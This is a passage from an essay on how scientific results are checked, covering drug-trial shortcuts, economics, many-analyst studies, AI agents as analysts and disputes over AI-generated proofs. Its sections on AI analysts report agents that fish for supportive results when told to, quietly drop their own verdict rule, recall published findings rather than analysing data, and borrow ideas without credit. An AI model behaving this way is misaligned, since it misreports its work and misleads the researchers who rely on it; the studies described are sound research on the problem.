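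**Simulated patients** can be used in two ways. One is to predict how each real patient would do on placebo, which removes some of the noise from the comparison. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the real outcomes, the number of patients needed falls by a fraction of about r². With r = 0.5, the trial needs 25% fewer patients, which would cut six months from a two-year recruitment. The other is to simulate the drug's effect as well and skip the real patients. This could save nearly all the time if it worked, but the simulation would need data on what the drug does in the body, and for a new drug the trial is supposed to provide that data. Insilico is still running its trial even though it has software that predicts trial outcomes.

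**Organoids** are small clumps of human cells that imitate an organ and could replace some animal tests. In a 2022 study of 27 drugs, a related device called a "liver chip" identified 87% of those that had harmed patients' livers despite passing animal tests, and it raised no false alarms. Replacing animal tests would probably save less than a year directly, because companies run many of the longest animal studies alongside human trials. Identifying harmful drugs before they reach patients may be more valuable, but a liver chip can't detect damage to the heart.

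Choosing better candidates would help too, mostly by reducing failures. If AI raised the Phase II success rate from 29% to 40%, companies would start trials of about nine drugs for each one approved, instead of about thirteen. But each successful drug would still spend about as long in trials as it does now.

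## Why do macroeconomics, ecology and other observational sciences resist fast checking?

A drug trial is slow, but researchers know how to run one: they assign patients at random and wait. Economists can't set countries' interest rates by tossing a coin, and nobody can rerun the last century with a different climate. Scientists in these fields mostly have to work with whatever happened, and they face up to five separate obstacles:

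1. There are few independent cases. The United States went through only 12 recessions between 1948 and 2020.
2. Nobody assigns the cause at random. Central banks raise interest rates because of what they expect the economy to do.
3. Outcomes are slow. A tree seedling takes decades to reach the forest canopy.
4. The system changes. The US Federal Reserve controls interest rates differently now than it did before 2008, so older data may be a poor guide.
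5. Researchers disagree about what to measure.

The last obstacle can reverse a result on its own. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) had 150 AI agents independently analyze the same data from the New York Stock Exchange. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it shrank by 4.6%. Both can be right, because fewer shares can be worth more money if prices rise. More data wouldn't settle which is the right measure of volume.

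### What does an interest-rate rise do?

Suppose that raising the interest rate by one percentage point lowers a country's output by 1% over the next year, and that the central bank does this only when it expects that output would otherwise be 2% above normal. After every rise, output will be about 1% above normal, and anyone who only compares years with and without a rise will conclude that higher rates stimulate the economy. To find the real effect, economists have to isolate rate changes that weren't a response to the outlook. They use the term "identification" for the assumptions that let them treat the remaining correlation as causal.

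Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans (1999) assumed that the Federal Reserve reacts to output and prices within the same quarter, but that output and prices don't react to the interest rate until the next one. Any part of a rate change that their model can't predict from this information and past data counts as a "shock". They found that a one-point shock lowers output by at most about 0.7%. Romer and Romer (2004) instead used the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts. They removed the part of each rate change that the forecasts could explain and assumed that the rest was unrelated to the outlook. They estimated that a one-point shock lowers industrial production by about 4.3%.

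Both assumptions are defensible, but either could be wrong. Businesses might react to a rate rise within weeks, and the officials who set rates might know things that the staff forecasts leave out. The two teams could share all their data and code without learning which assumption is true.

Part of the gap is expected, because industrial production swings more than total output. Coibion (2012) traced much of the rest to how far and how long interest rates rose after a shock, how many past months the model included, and whether the data covered the years around 1980, when the Federal Reserve targeted bank reserves instead of interest rates. After adjusting for these, Coibion found a medium-sized effect with both approaches. This progress came eight years after the second estimate, and both approaches still depend on their original assumptions.

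### 350 years of economic growth

Identification isn't the only problem. Suppose a government claims that a reform has raised average growth from 2.0% to 2.3% a year. This would make the economy about 9% larger after 30 years, so it is worth knowing whether the claim is true. If yearly growth varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, a test with 80% power at the 5% level needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 0.3² = 7.85 × 4 / 0.09 ≈ 350 independent years.

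Even this is optimistic, because it treats the old average of 2.0% as known exactly. If economists also have to estimate that average, they need about 700 years of data before the reform and 700 after it. Monthly figures hardly help, because average growth over a period depends almost entirely on the size of the economy at the start and the end.

Using many countries adds limited information because recessions tend to hit them together. If growth in any two of k countries has a correlation of r, their average is as informative as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent countries. For 35 countries and r = 0.3, that is about 3, so the test would still take more than 110 years. Economists can cancel out the shared ups and downs by comparing countries that adopted the reform with countries that didn't, but this works only if the two groups would have grown alike without the reform, which is another identification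 assumption.

Large effects are much easier to detect. If the reform raised growth by 3 percentage points instead of 0.3, the same formula would give three and a half years. But most of the effects economists argue about are small.

### Weather forecasts and climate projections

A field can rely on observations and still check its results quickly. Meteorologists can't experiment on the atmosphere, but they score their forecasts every day. A year of daily forecasts for thousands of places gives them many cases to check, the physics doesn't change, and everyone accepts the thermometer readings.

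AI developers can even test a model on past weather, as long as they keep it out of the training data. Lam and colleagues (2023) trained Google DeepMind's GraphCast on weather data from 1979 to 2017 and tested it on data from 2018. GraphCast beat the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy.

A projection of the global temperature in 2100 relies on much of the same physics, but it can be checked against only one outcome, more than 70 years from now. The projection also assumes a level of emissions, so if people emit less, the temperature will differ from the projected one even if the climate model is right.

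Climate scientists can at least check old projections against the warming that followed. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) did this for 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten agreed with the observations, and 14 did after the researchers adjusted for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. This is good evidence that the models get global temperature right over a few decades, but much weaker evidence that they can predict rainfall in one region at the end of the century.

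### A field experiment that reversed after 12 years

Ecologists can often identify causes by running experiments, but they still have to wait for the results. At Cedar Creek in Minnesota, Reich and colleagues (2018) compared 88 grassland plots, some with extra carbon dioxide and some without. Some plots contained C3 grasses, which photosynthesize like wheat, and others contained C4 grasses, which photosynthesize like maize. Theory predicts that extra carbon dioxide helps C3 plants more.

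For 12 years the results agreed with the theory. Over the next eight years the pattern reversed, and the extra carbon dioxide increased growth in the C4 plots but not in the C3 plots. Changes in the supply of nitrogen from the soil explain part of the reversal.

A research grant typically lasts three to five years, and a study of that length would have confirmed the theory. No number of AI systems analyzing the first 12 years of data could have observed the reversal. At best, an AI system could have predicted it from knowledge of soil nitrogen, but the ecologists would still have had to wait to check the prediction.

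Melillo and colleagues (2017) kept soil in a Massachusetts forest 5 °C warmer than its surroundings for 26 years, and the soil alternated between periods when it lost carbon and periods when it didn't.

### Same data, different answers

Once they have the data, researchers still have to decide which observations to exclude, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to use. In a many-analyst study, the organizers give many teams the same data and question to find out how much these decisions matter.

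For *Same data, different analysts* (2025), Gould and colleagues recruited 174 teams of ecologists and evolutionary biologists. Some used measurements of 3,720 blue tit chicks to analyze whether chicks grow less when they have more siblings. Others used data from 351 plots in Australia to analyze how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. For a social science study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues had 73 teams use surveys from 31 countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care.

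| Question | Estimates | Significantly negative | No clear effect | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do siblings affect a chick's growth? | 131 | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| Does grass affect eucalyptus seedlings? | 79 | 19% | 67% | 14% |
| Does immigration affect support for social policy? | 1,253 | About 25% | About 58% | 17% |

Of the 74 blue tit teams, 64 concluded that siblings reduce growth, though 27 of those had reservations. The teams disagreed much more about the size of the effect. Their estimates, expressed as correlations, ranged from −0.91 to +0.36, with an average of −0.34. The eucalyptus teams disagreed even about the direction. Of 63 teams, 31 found no relationship, 18 found a negative one, 6 a positive one and 8 a mixture. In the immigration study, 16 teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which brought the total to 89 conclusions. Teams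 rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with the data in 12.

The blue tit data came from an experiment in which researchers moved chicks between nests to make some broods larger and others smaller. Analysts can therefore disagree widely about experimental data too.

### What explained the spread?

Gould and colleagues could explain very little of the variation in results. Analyses that used unusual variables, and those that reviewers rated poorly, were no further from the average than others. The ratings were a weak test, though, because reviewers of the same analysis hardly agreed. A few extreme results did have clear causes. One of the outlying eucalyptus estimates used only 18 of the 351 plots. The highest and lowest blue tit estimates came from the same analyst, who had put two almost interchangeable counts of the chicks into one model, so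 small differences in the data determined which count the effect was attributed to.

Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 decisions that teams had made, such as which countries to include, and these explained 2.6% of the variation in the estimates. Team members' expertise and attitudes explained at most 1.2%, and about 95% remained unexplained. Part of the reason is probably that the effect of one choice seems to depend heavily on the others, which a list of separate decisions can't capture. In a simulation where the 2,304 models differed only in the choices the organizers had programmed, 23 such decisions still explained only about 16% of the variation.

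The questions also caused part of the spread. Engzell, in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), objects that the immigration study tested several hypotheses instead of one, since it had six measures of policy support and at least two of immigration. Immigration could reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for pensions. Breznau and Rinke, in *Reply to Engzell* (2023), reply that they wanted to imitate how social scientists usually work, not find the best possible test.

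An earlier study of whether football referees give dark-skinned players more red cards suggests that sharper questions would reduce disagreement between research teams. According to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* (2025), sociologists who reanalyzed that study found that the teams had interpreted its question in four different ways. But Gould and colleagues doubt that scientists will give up broad questions, because those are the ones that interest them.

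### Reproducing a result and establishing it

As in machine learning, reproducing a study's numbers doesn't establish its conclusion. A dispute over the immigration study is an example.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalyzed the 1,253 estimates and concluded that the researchers' politics had influenced them after all. Teams that favored immigration tended to find that it increases support for social policy, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. They argue that the original study missed this because it adjusted for the teams' modeling choices, which would remove any effect ideology had through those choices.

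In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026), Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but rejected their conclusion that ideology influenced research teams' results. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that Borjas and Breznau had adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, using categories so narrow that some contained only one team. Adjusting for a one-team category absorbs that team's entire result, so four teams effectively dropped out. Those teams' results contradicted the ideology hypothesis, and the effect was no longer significant when they were included. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect only in the original and two close variants. Their objection is convincing, though a lack of significance among 71 teams doesn't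 prove that ideology has no influence.

AI agents have made it easy to reproduce published results when the code is available. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to reproduce 72 published results on immigration. With the original code, both agents matched the published estimates. With only a description of the statistical models and the published results, Codex matched 39% exactly and Claude Code under 1%, although both usually got the direction and significance right. The original paper had left out some necessary details, such as how to handle the income value 999,996, which meant the person hadn't answered.

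Agents can also look for coding errors, some of which matter a great deal. Reinhart and Rogoff (2010) reported that growth averaged −0.1% a year in rich countries whose public debt exceeded 90% of national income. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) obtained the spreadsheet and found that a formula left out five countries. After they corrected this and changed which years to include and how to weight countries, the average was 2.2%. An AI agent could probably find the faulty formula in minutes. But the corrected figure doesn't settle whether debt slows growth, because slow growth also increases debt.

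### AI agents as the analysts

A many-analyst study used to require months of work by dozens of teams. Researchers can now run one with AI agents in about a day. They can also assign beliefs to the agents at random, which was impossible with human teams.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents opposing beliefs about four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for social policy and whether coffee is good for health. They told every agent to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds, seeing results along the way, and chose one to report. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results. The gap grew as they explored further, and widened again when they chose what to report. One agent took a negative correlation as evidence that immigration reduces support for social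 policy. Another saw nearly the same correlation, attributed it to differences between countries, and adjusted for them.

The agents' beliefs produced a gap even after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no relationship with support. Miao and colleagues also report that the gap on the real data was 72% as large as the one between human teams. Unlike the result on shuffled data, that comparison relies on the human result that Auspurg and Brüderl dispute.

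An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the analyses, and most of the human experts who reviewed a sample agreed in 78% of cases. The reviewers may well have been right about each analysis, since the bias came from the choice among analyses, which they couldn't see.

Other experiments suggest that a belief alone doesn't always have this effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents an anti-immigration view, the agents changed their methods, but their average estimates and verdicts stayed about the same. This may be because these agents reported all their models, which left less room for selection. An explicit instruction to look for support raised the share of Claude Code's runs that declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly changed. With the instruction, the agent tended to leave out the rule it otherwise applied to turn estimates into a verdict.

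*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern in 4,946 runs on three datasets. Telling an agent that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. But agents encouraged to hunt for a supportive result supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than skeptical ones, even among runs that passed an AI audit. The largest gap was in data from a randomized trial.

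### More analyses of the same evidence

In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, a run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. At that price, a thousand competent analyses of a dataset would cost about $1,680, but they would all share the dataset's chance features, such as which people happened to answer the survey.

Suppose these accidents cause an error with a standard deviation of 0.8, and analysts' choices add an independent error of 0.6. A single analysis then has a typical error of √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0. For the average of N analyses, it is

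√(0.8² + 0.6²/N),

which never falls below 0.8, however large N is. Even this assumes that the analysts' errors cancel out. If every analysis relies on the same mistaken identification assumption, the average is just as biased as each of them. And an analyst who reports only the highest of 100 versions will overstate the effect by about 1.5 on average.

Agents based on the same model also analyze data too similarly to count as independent analysts, so agreement among 50 of them may be little more informative than one agent's result. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, all 50 agents based on Claude Opus measured market efficiency with the same statistic, while 87% of the 100 agents based on Claude Sonnet used a different kind.

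Running many analyses can still be useful if researchers publish all of them. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would support a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. A low m-value is a warning that somebody may have picked the result. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if people chose among plausible analyses at random. However, the method depends on how well the agents cover the reasonable options. *When AI Analysts Disagree* found that the agents never made some of the choices that human researchers made.

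### What makes checking faster?

Natural experiments can replace random assignment when an outside event changes the cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For interest rates, Gertler and Karadi (2015) used the movement of financial markets in the half hour around Federal Reserve announcements. Little else happens in such a short window, so the movement mostly reflects surprise about the announcement, and there are far fewer other explanations to rule out than over a whole quarter. The method is imperfect because the surprise may also convey news about the economy. Nakamura and Steinsson (2018) found that forecasters tend to expect more growth after a surprise rate rise, apparently because they infer that the Federal Reserve has seen good news.

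Field trials are possible more often than people assume. Egger and colleagues (2022) studied a program that gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in randomly chosen Kenyan villages. They measured the effect on the whole local economy, including families who received nothing, and estimated that each dollar given increased local output by about $2.50. Central banks will not set interest rates at random, but trials like this can test parts of the theories that economists use to predict the effects of those rates.

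Preregistration means committing to an analysis before seeing the results, which makes selective reporting harder. Gould and colleagues cite estimates that selective reporting inflates average published effects in ecology and evolutionary biology by 30% to 150%, so preregistration could help a lot. But it doesn't make researchers choose the same analysis, and the immigration teams still disagreed after submitting their plans in advance.

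It also works less well when AI agents analyze old data, because a model may have read the published results during training. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents recalled the findings of the red-card study instead of analyzing the data. The safest remedy is to have agents commit to an analysis before anyone collects the data, but then checking the result again means waiting for new data.

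Researchers can also publish forecasts now and score them later. This works well for quantities such as next quarter's inflation, and an AI system that makes thousands of forecasts will soon have a track record. But a good forecast doesn't establish a cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but forcing the needle back up won't prevent it. Similarly, a model that predicts recessions reliably could still be wrong about whether cutting interest rates would prevent one.

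## How is a correct result shown to be new and important?

Once a result has passed a check for correctness, scientists still want to know whether anyone had published it before, who found it first and whether it matters. The first two questions are harder to answer for AI-generated results because AI systems are trained on much of the published literature and usually can't trace an idea to its source.

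### Why no search proves that a result is new

A theorem is new if no earlier paper contains it. A search that finds nothing makes this more likely but doesn't prove it, because a single overlooked paper would refute it. Suppose half of the problems on a list have forgotten solutions, and a careful search finds an existing solution 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a solution exists anyway is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. Repeating the same search barely lowers this chance, because it will mostly miss the same papers.

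Old solutions are easy to miss because a paper may use different vocabulary, prove something more general or never mention the problem. Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark deep in a 1981 paper had solved one of Paul Erdős's problems, number 1089, without the author realizing it.

### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in more than 1,000 papers. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. The site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones in August 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). "Open" originally meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution.

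In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found them in old papers. Bloom called the announcement a misrepresentation, and Weil deleted it. The searches were still useful. According to Scientific American, two mathematicians, Sawhney and Mark Sellke, used ChatGPT to find the solutions, along with partial solutions to 11 more problems. Over the following months AI tools helped move about 100 problems to "solved", mostly by searching the literature.

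On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Erdős Problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from a language model. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a model had solved autonomously before any human. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. Barreto wrote that he had now made this mistake twice, and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully.

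Less than two weeks later, the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. Nobody has found an earlier solution. Tao called the result a milestone, but noted that people had found similar results with similar proofs, and that the model had received some feedback after a first attempt. He wrote that in most previous cases a solution had later turned up in the literature.

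In Google DeepMind's trial of Aletheia, only 13 of the 63 correct answers addressed the question Erdős intended. According to Quanta Magazine, nine of those 13 problems already had forgotten solutions, which left four new ones. Counting every correct answer as new would have overstated the number of new results about sixteenfold.

Problem 124, for example, had an unexpectedly easy version. The problem asks whether, for suitable sets of bases such as 3, 4 and 7, every large enough number is a sum of powers of those bases, using each power of each base at most once. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI tool from the startup Harmonic, proved a version in which 1 counts as a power of every base, because d⁰ = 1. Excluding 1 makes the problem much harder, and the proof didn't cover that case.

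The community now keeps more careful records. A public list that Tao started separates AI solutions with no known precursor from those later found to have one. It has other headings for literature searches, formalizations and work done jointly with people. An entry moves from the first group to the second if someone finds a precursor, so the list reflects only what people have found so far. New solutions have become more common. In May 2026, another Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems, for a few hundred dollars each.

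### The Navier–Stokes dispute

When two groups announce related results within a day, readers can't tell from the literature who deserves credit. On 8 September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released proofs that solutions to several fluid equations, including the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, can blow up under a smooth force. OpenAI announced its proof for the Navier–Stokes equations 12 hours later, Quanta Magazine reports.

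Buckmaster and Alpöge had reached their Euler result on 15 August, building on years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster says almost nobody else was pursuing this approach. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* quotes him as saying that it was therefore "a bright red flag" to hear that OpenAI's proof also used a force. He and Alpöge had also been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster doesn't claim to know that the model trained on those sessions, but he says he asked whether it had and got no answer.

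OpenAI says it began on 1 September after hearing rumors that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. It gave different groups of agents all four official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. When some agents unexpectedly solved a version of the Euler problem without a force, the company moved most of its resources to Navier–Stokes and gave the agents that solution. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. At first it said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes its later statement that Buckmaster's prompts over the previous two months could not have influenced the system "in any way, including training".

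The two sides also disagree about their private talks. Buckmaster says Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship, and asked "Why would you ruin your career?" when Buckmaster threatened to go public. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck replies that he never asked to remove Alpöge from his own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster could be lead author of a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of that rewrite. He apologized for the career remark. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his team had acted with integrity and had offered to let the pair publish first.

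The choice of a forced flow is weaker evidence of copying than it may seem. Versions C and D of the official problem allow a force, so agents told to prove them had good reason to use one. TNW's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* suggests that a company that thought the allegation baseless wouldn't normally offer to recognize its rivals' priority, but Bubeck had already made such an offer in his first message to Alpöge. By OpenAI's own account, however, the model did not simply receive the problem and solve it. Nobody disputes, either, that the rumor about the pair's work prompted OpenAI's whole effort. TNW suggests that the rest could be settled with the help of the agents' logs, details of the pair's OpenAI accounts, and information on whether the terms allowed the company to train on their drafts.

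### Missing credit in the Yang–Mills proof

In the Yang–Mills dispute, Douglas and colleagues, the committee that assessed OpenAI's proof, write that the earlier work the construction builds on "is not properly credited". They consider it part of their job to check for fair attribution as well as correctness, and plan to do so for every proof submitted to them.

In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" that outside experts can help turn into scientific understanding. That is a reasonable description of a huge formal proof that nobody yet understands, but a poor excuse for missing citations. Readers will credit OpenAI with other people's ideas until someone traces where they came from, which requires experts, who are scarce.

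### What a formal proof leaves out about its origins

Lean's kernel checks only the proof term, so it accepts a copied proof as well as an original one. It has no access to the prompts, drafts or training data behind the proof. The file shows which library theorems the proof uses, but these are often routine facts, and the key idea may have come from a paper that isn't cited there.

Comparing two proofs gives some evidence of whether they were found independently. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) is about measuring how much formal proofs differ, and OpenAI cites the differences between its Euler proof and the pair's in its defense. But someone who learns a key idea can use it to write a very different proof, and two people working independently may find the same short proof because it is the natural one.

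Dated records are more useful. A mathematician can publish a hash, a short string computed from the file of an unpublished proof, and reveal the file later. Anyone can then confirm that the proof existed when the hash was published, though not that its author found it independently. Talks also provide dated records. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) reports in its disclosure statement that the authors started in April 2025 and had their main ideas by February 2026. The statement lists three places where they presented the work that spring and names the seven lemmas and propositions that AI models proved. Readers can check the talks, but they have to trust the authors' account of how the work was divided between them and the AI models.

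### Are AI-generated research ideas new?

Research proposals are harder to compare with the literature than theorems are, because they have no exact statement. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited over 100 researchers who study language models. Forty-nine wrote ideas, and 79 reviewers scored these ideas and AI-generated ones without knowing which were which. The AI ideas got about 5.6 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.8 for the human ones.

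The advantage disappeared when people tried the ideas. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers randomly assigned human or AI ideas to 43 experts, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers blind. The overall score fell by about two points for the AI ideas and about 0.6 for the human ideas. The AI ideas ended up slightly behind, though with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance. Reviewers can see from a finished paper whether the experiments worked and which comparisons are missing, which they have to imagine when reading a proposal.

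Some of the apparent novelty also came from borrowing. In *All That Glitters Is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents, rather than judge how novel they seemed. They found that 24% either paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed heavily from existing work, without acknowledging it. Plagiarism detection software did poorly because it looks for matching words, and the documents were worded differently from their sources.

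The difference in instructions probably matters a lot. A reviewer who doesn't recognize an idea is likely to call it new, so a model that borrows from obscure papers can score well. A system that judges its own ideas can make the same mistake. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) found that The AI Scientist, an automated research system, checked novelty with simple keyword searches and labeled well-known techniques as new.

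These studies used models from 2024, and current ones search far better. But Kong and colleagues, who surveyed work up to June 2026, conclude that even the best models don't judge novelty reliably. The uncredited geometry solutions in the second First Proof round are a more recent case of borrowing.

Originality also comes in degrees. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined the methods in a collection of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, and classed some as new and others as combinations of known methods. One manuscript shows that a fluid under a suitable force can act as a universal computer. The result may well be new, but the construction combines three existing ideas. A new combination can still be more valuable than a new method that has no further use.

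### Correct, new and unremarkable

Many of the early AI solutions to Erdős problems impressed few specialists. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Nature that the solution to Problem 1196 was "reasonably interesting", unlike the ones in the preceding months. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. People who had tried it usually began by translating it into probability theory, but GPT worked on it in its original terms. Its proof implicitly revealed a link between numbers and probability that others could use.

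Probably the most important AI solution to an Erdős problem was OpenAI's answer to the unit distance problem in May 2026. In 1946 Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory. In a companion paper that OpenAI had solicited, the Fields medalist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the result to the Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". More independent evidence came within weeks, when four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another famous Erdős conjecture.

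Even so, Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several of the experts OpenAI consulted thought a proof that Erdős was right would have been far richer. Such a proof would have had to explain why no arrangement of points can do better, while a counterexample can settle a question without explaining much else.

An expert who directs the work can also influence how useful the result is. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, supervised Claude through more than 110 drafts of a theoretical physics paper. In *Vibe physics*, he says the paper took two weeks instead of the usual year, but that he needed his own expertise to judge whether the work was accurate. He calls the physics paper perhaps his most important, "not for the physics, but for the method". A grader who looked only at the calculation would have missed what he valued most about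 the paper.

Some mathematicians object to AI companies choosing the questions. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) complains that mathematicians didn't ask for the work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts in that release, from about 4,000 attempted problems. A theorem's value doesn't depend on whether mathematicians asked for it, but a company that picks problems because they are famous, or because its model can solve them, may pick different ones from a mathematician who is trying to understand a subject.

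### Citations, prizes and quicker measures

The usual measures of importance are slow because they depend on what other scientists do next. Before citing a paper, they have to read it, use it in their own work and get that work published, which often takes a year or two. Unusual work can take longer to be cited. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) measured novelty by whether a paper cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited after three years, but more likely after 15.

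Prizes come even later. Fortunato and colleagues (2014) found that only 11% of Nobel prizes in physics before 1940 went to discoveries more than 20 years old, compared with 60% since 1985. AlphaFold 2 was a rare exception. Its developers shared the 2024 chemistry prize, four years after its success in the CASP contest.

Peer review takes only weeks, but reviewers' scores are a poor guide to a paper's importance. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review 166 submissions, and the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) later compared the accepted papers' scores with their citations and found no correlation. Scores tracked citations better for rejected papers, so reviewers may be able to recognize weak work but not pick out the most influential.

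A better early sign is whether other people can do something new with a result, as happened within weeks of the unit distance counterexample. Mathematicians could measure part of this automatically by counting how many later proofs in a shared Lean library use a theorem. But the count would favor convenient technical lemmas and miss papers that mainly change which questions people ask.

Models can already predict some outcomes of research. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-4.1 to predict which of two AI research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. It was right 77% of the time. On a smaller set of ideas about language models, it was right 64% of the time, while human experts were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. A tool like this could help a laboratory decide which experiments to run first.

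Predicting a benchmark score is easier than predicting importance, because running the experiment gives a definite answer within weeks. A model that predicts importance must be trained on examples of important work, and citations are the obvious way to identify them. But citations partly reflect an author's fame and how many people work on the topic, so the model would also learn to favor famous authors and popular topics. It would be least reliable for unusual papers that take 15 years to be recognized, because the recent ones would have few citations and be labeled unimportant in its training data.

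## Can AI systems do the checking?

Many results come without a formal proof, an evaluator or a quick experiment, and experts don't have time to read them all. An AI model can read each one in minutes. The best current systems find most errors that researchers plant in papers as a test, but they miss some and raise false alarms, so passing their checks doesn't establish that a result is correct.

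### Four ways to check with a model

| Method | What the model does | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | Reads the whole result and accepts or rejects it | One call to a model | Accepts a difficult step at face value |
| Error search | Lists everything that looks wrong | People have to sort through the list | Reports trivial or imaginary errors |
| Step checking | Judges each step or passage separately | At least one call per step | Rejects a valid step whose justification is elsewhere |
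| Voting or debate | Several models, or several runs of one, vote or argue | Several times the cost of grading | All of them make the same mistake |

Running an AI reviewer is usually cheap. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, paid about 30 cents per psychology paper for a review by GPT-5.5, and about $50 for one by the commercial service Refine.ink. The time a person spends reading the reviews can be a larger expense. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. After ten readings, a person has to go through about 100 suggestions to find one critical error.

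Their tool, PAT, tries to avoid this by dividing the paper by theme and using more computing power on the harder segments. It then merges the reports and uses web search to catch complaints based on papers or theorems that don't exist. In one mathematics paper, a single call to Gemini accepted a false claim, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

### Confirming an error is easier than finding one

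Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, consider a scientist who has many AI-written solutions, few of them valid, and little time to review them. Rejecting a valid solution may lose a discovery, while passing an invalid one only wastes reading time. They therefore limit the share of valid solutions that a checker may reject, for example to 5%, and try to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit.

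Their method, OSVerify, separates the search for errors from the decision about whether they matter:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts, and each part into two again if it is long enough.
2. The model looks for errors in the whole solution and in each part, always with the full text available.
3. A validator, normally the same model, receives one proposed error at a time. It decides whether the error is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It repeats this decision 16 times.
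4. OSVerify rejects the solution if any proposed error gets enough "serious" votes.

Checking a proposed error is easier than finding one, because it only requires examining that step and what depends on it, rather than searching a whole solution that may not contain an error. Nie and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak OpenAI model, on research-level proofs from First Proof. The model's scores correctly ranked pairs of one valid and one invalid solution 68% of the time, and pairs of one serious and one harmless proposed error 90% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because people labeled the solutions, while GPT-6 Astra labeled the errors.

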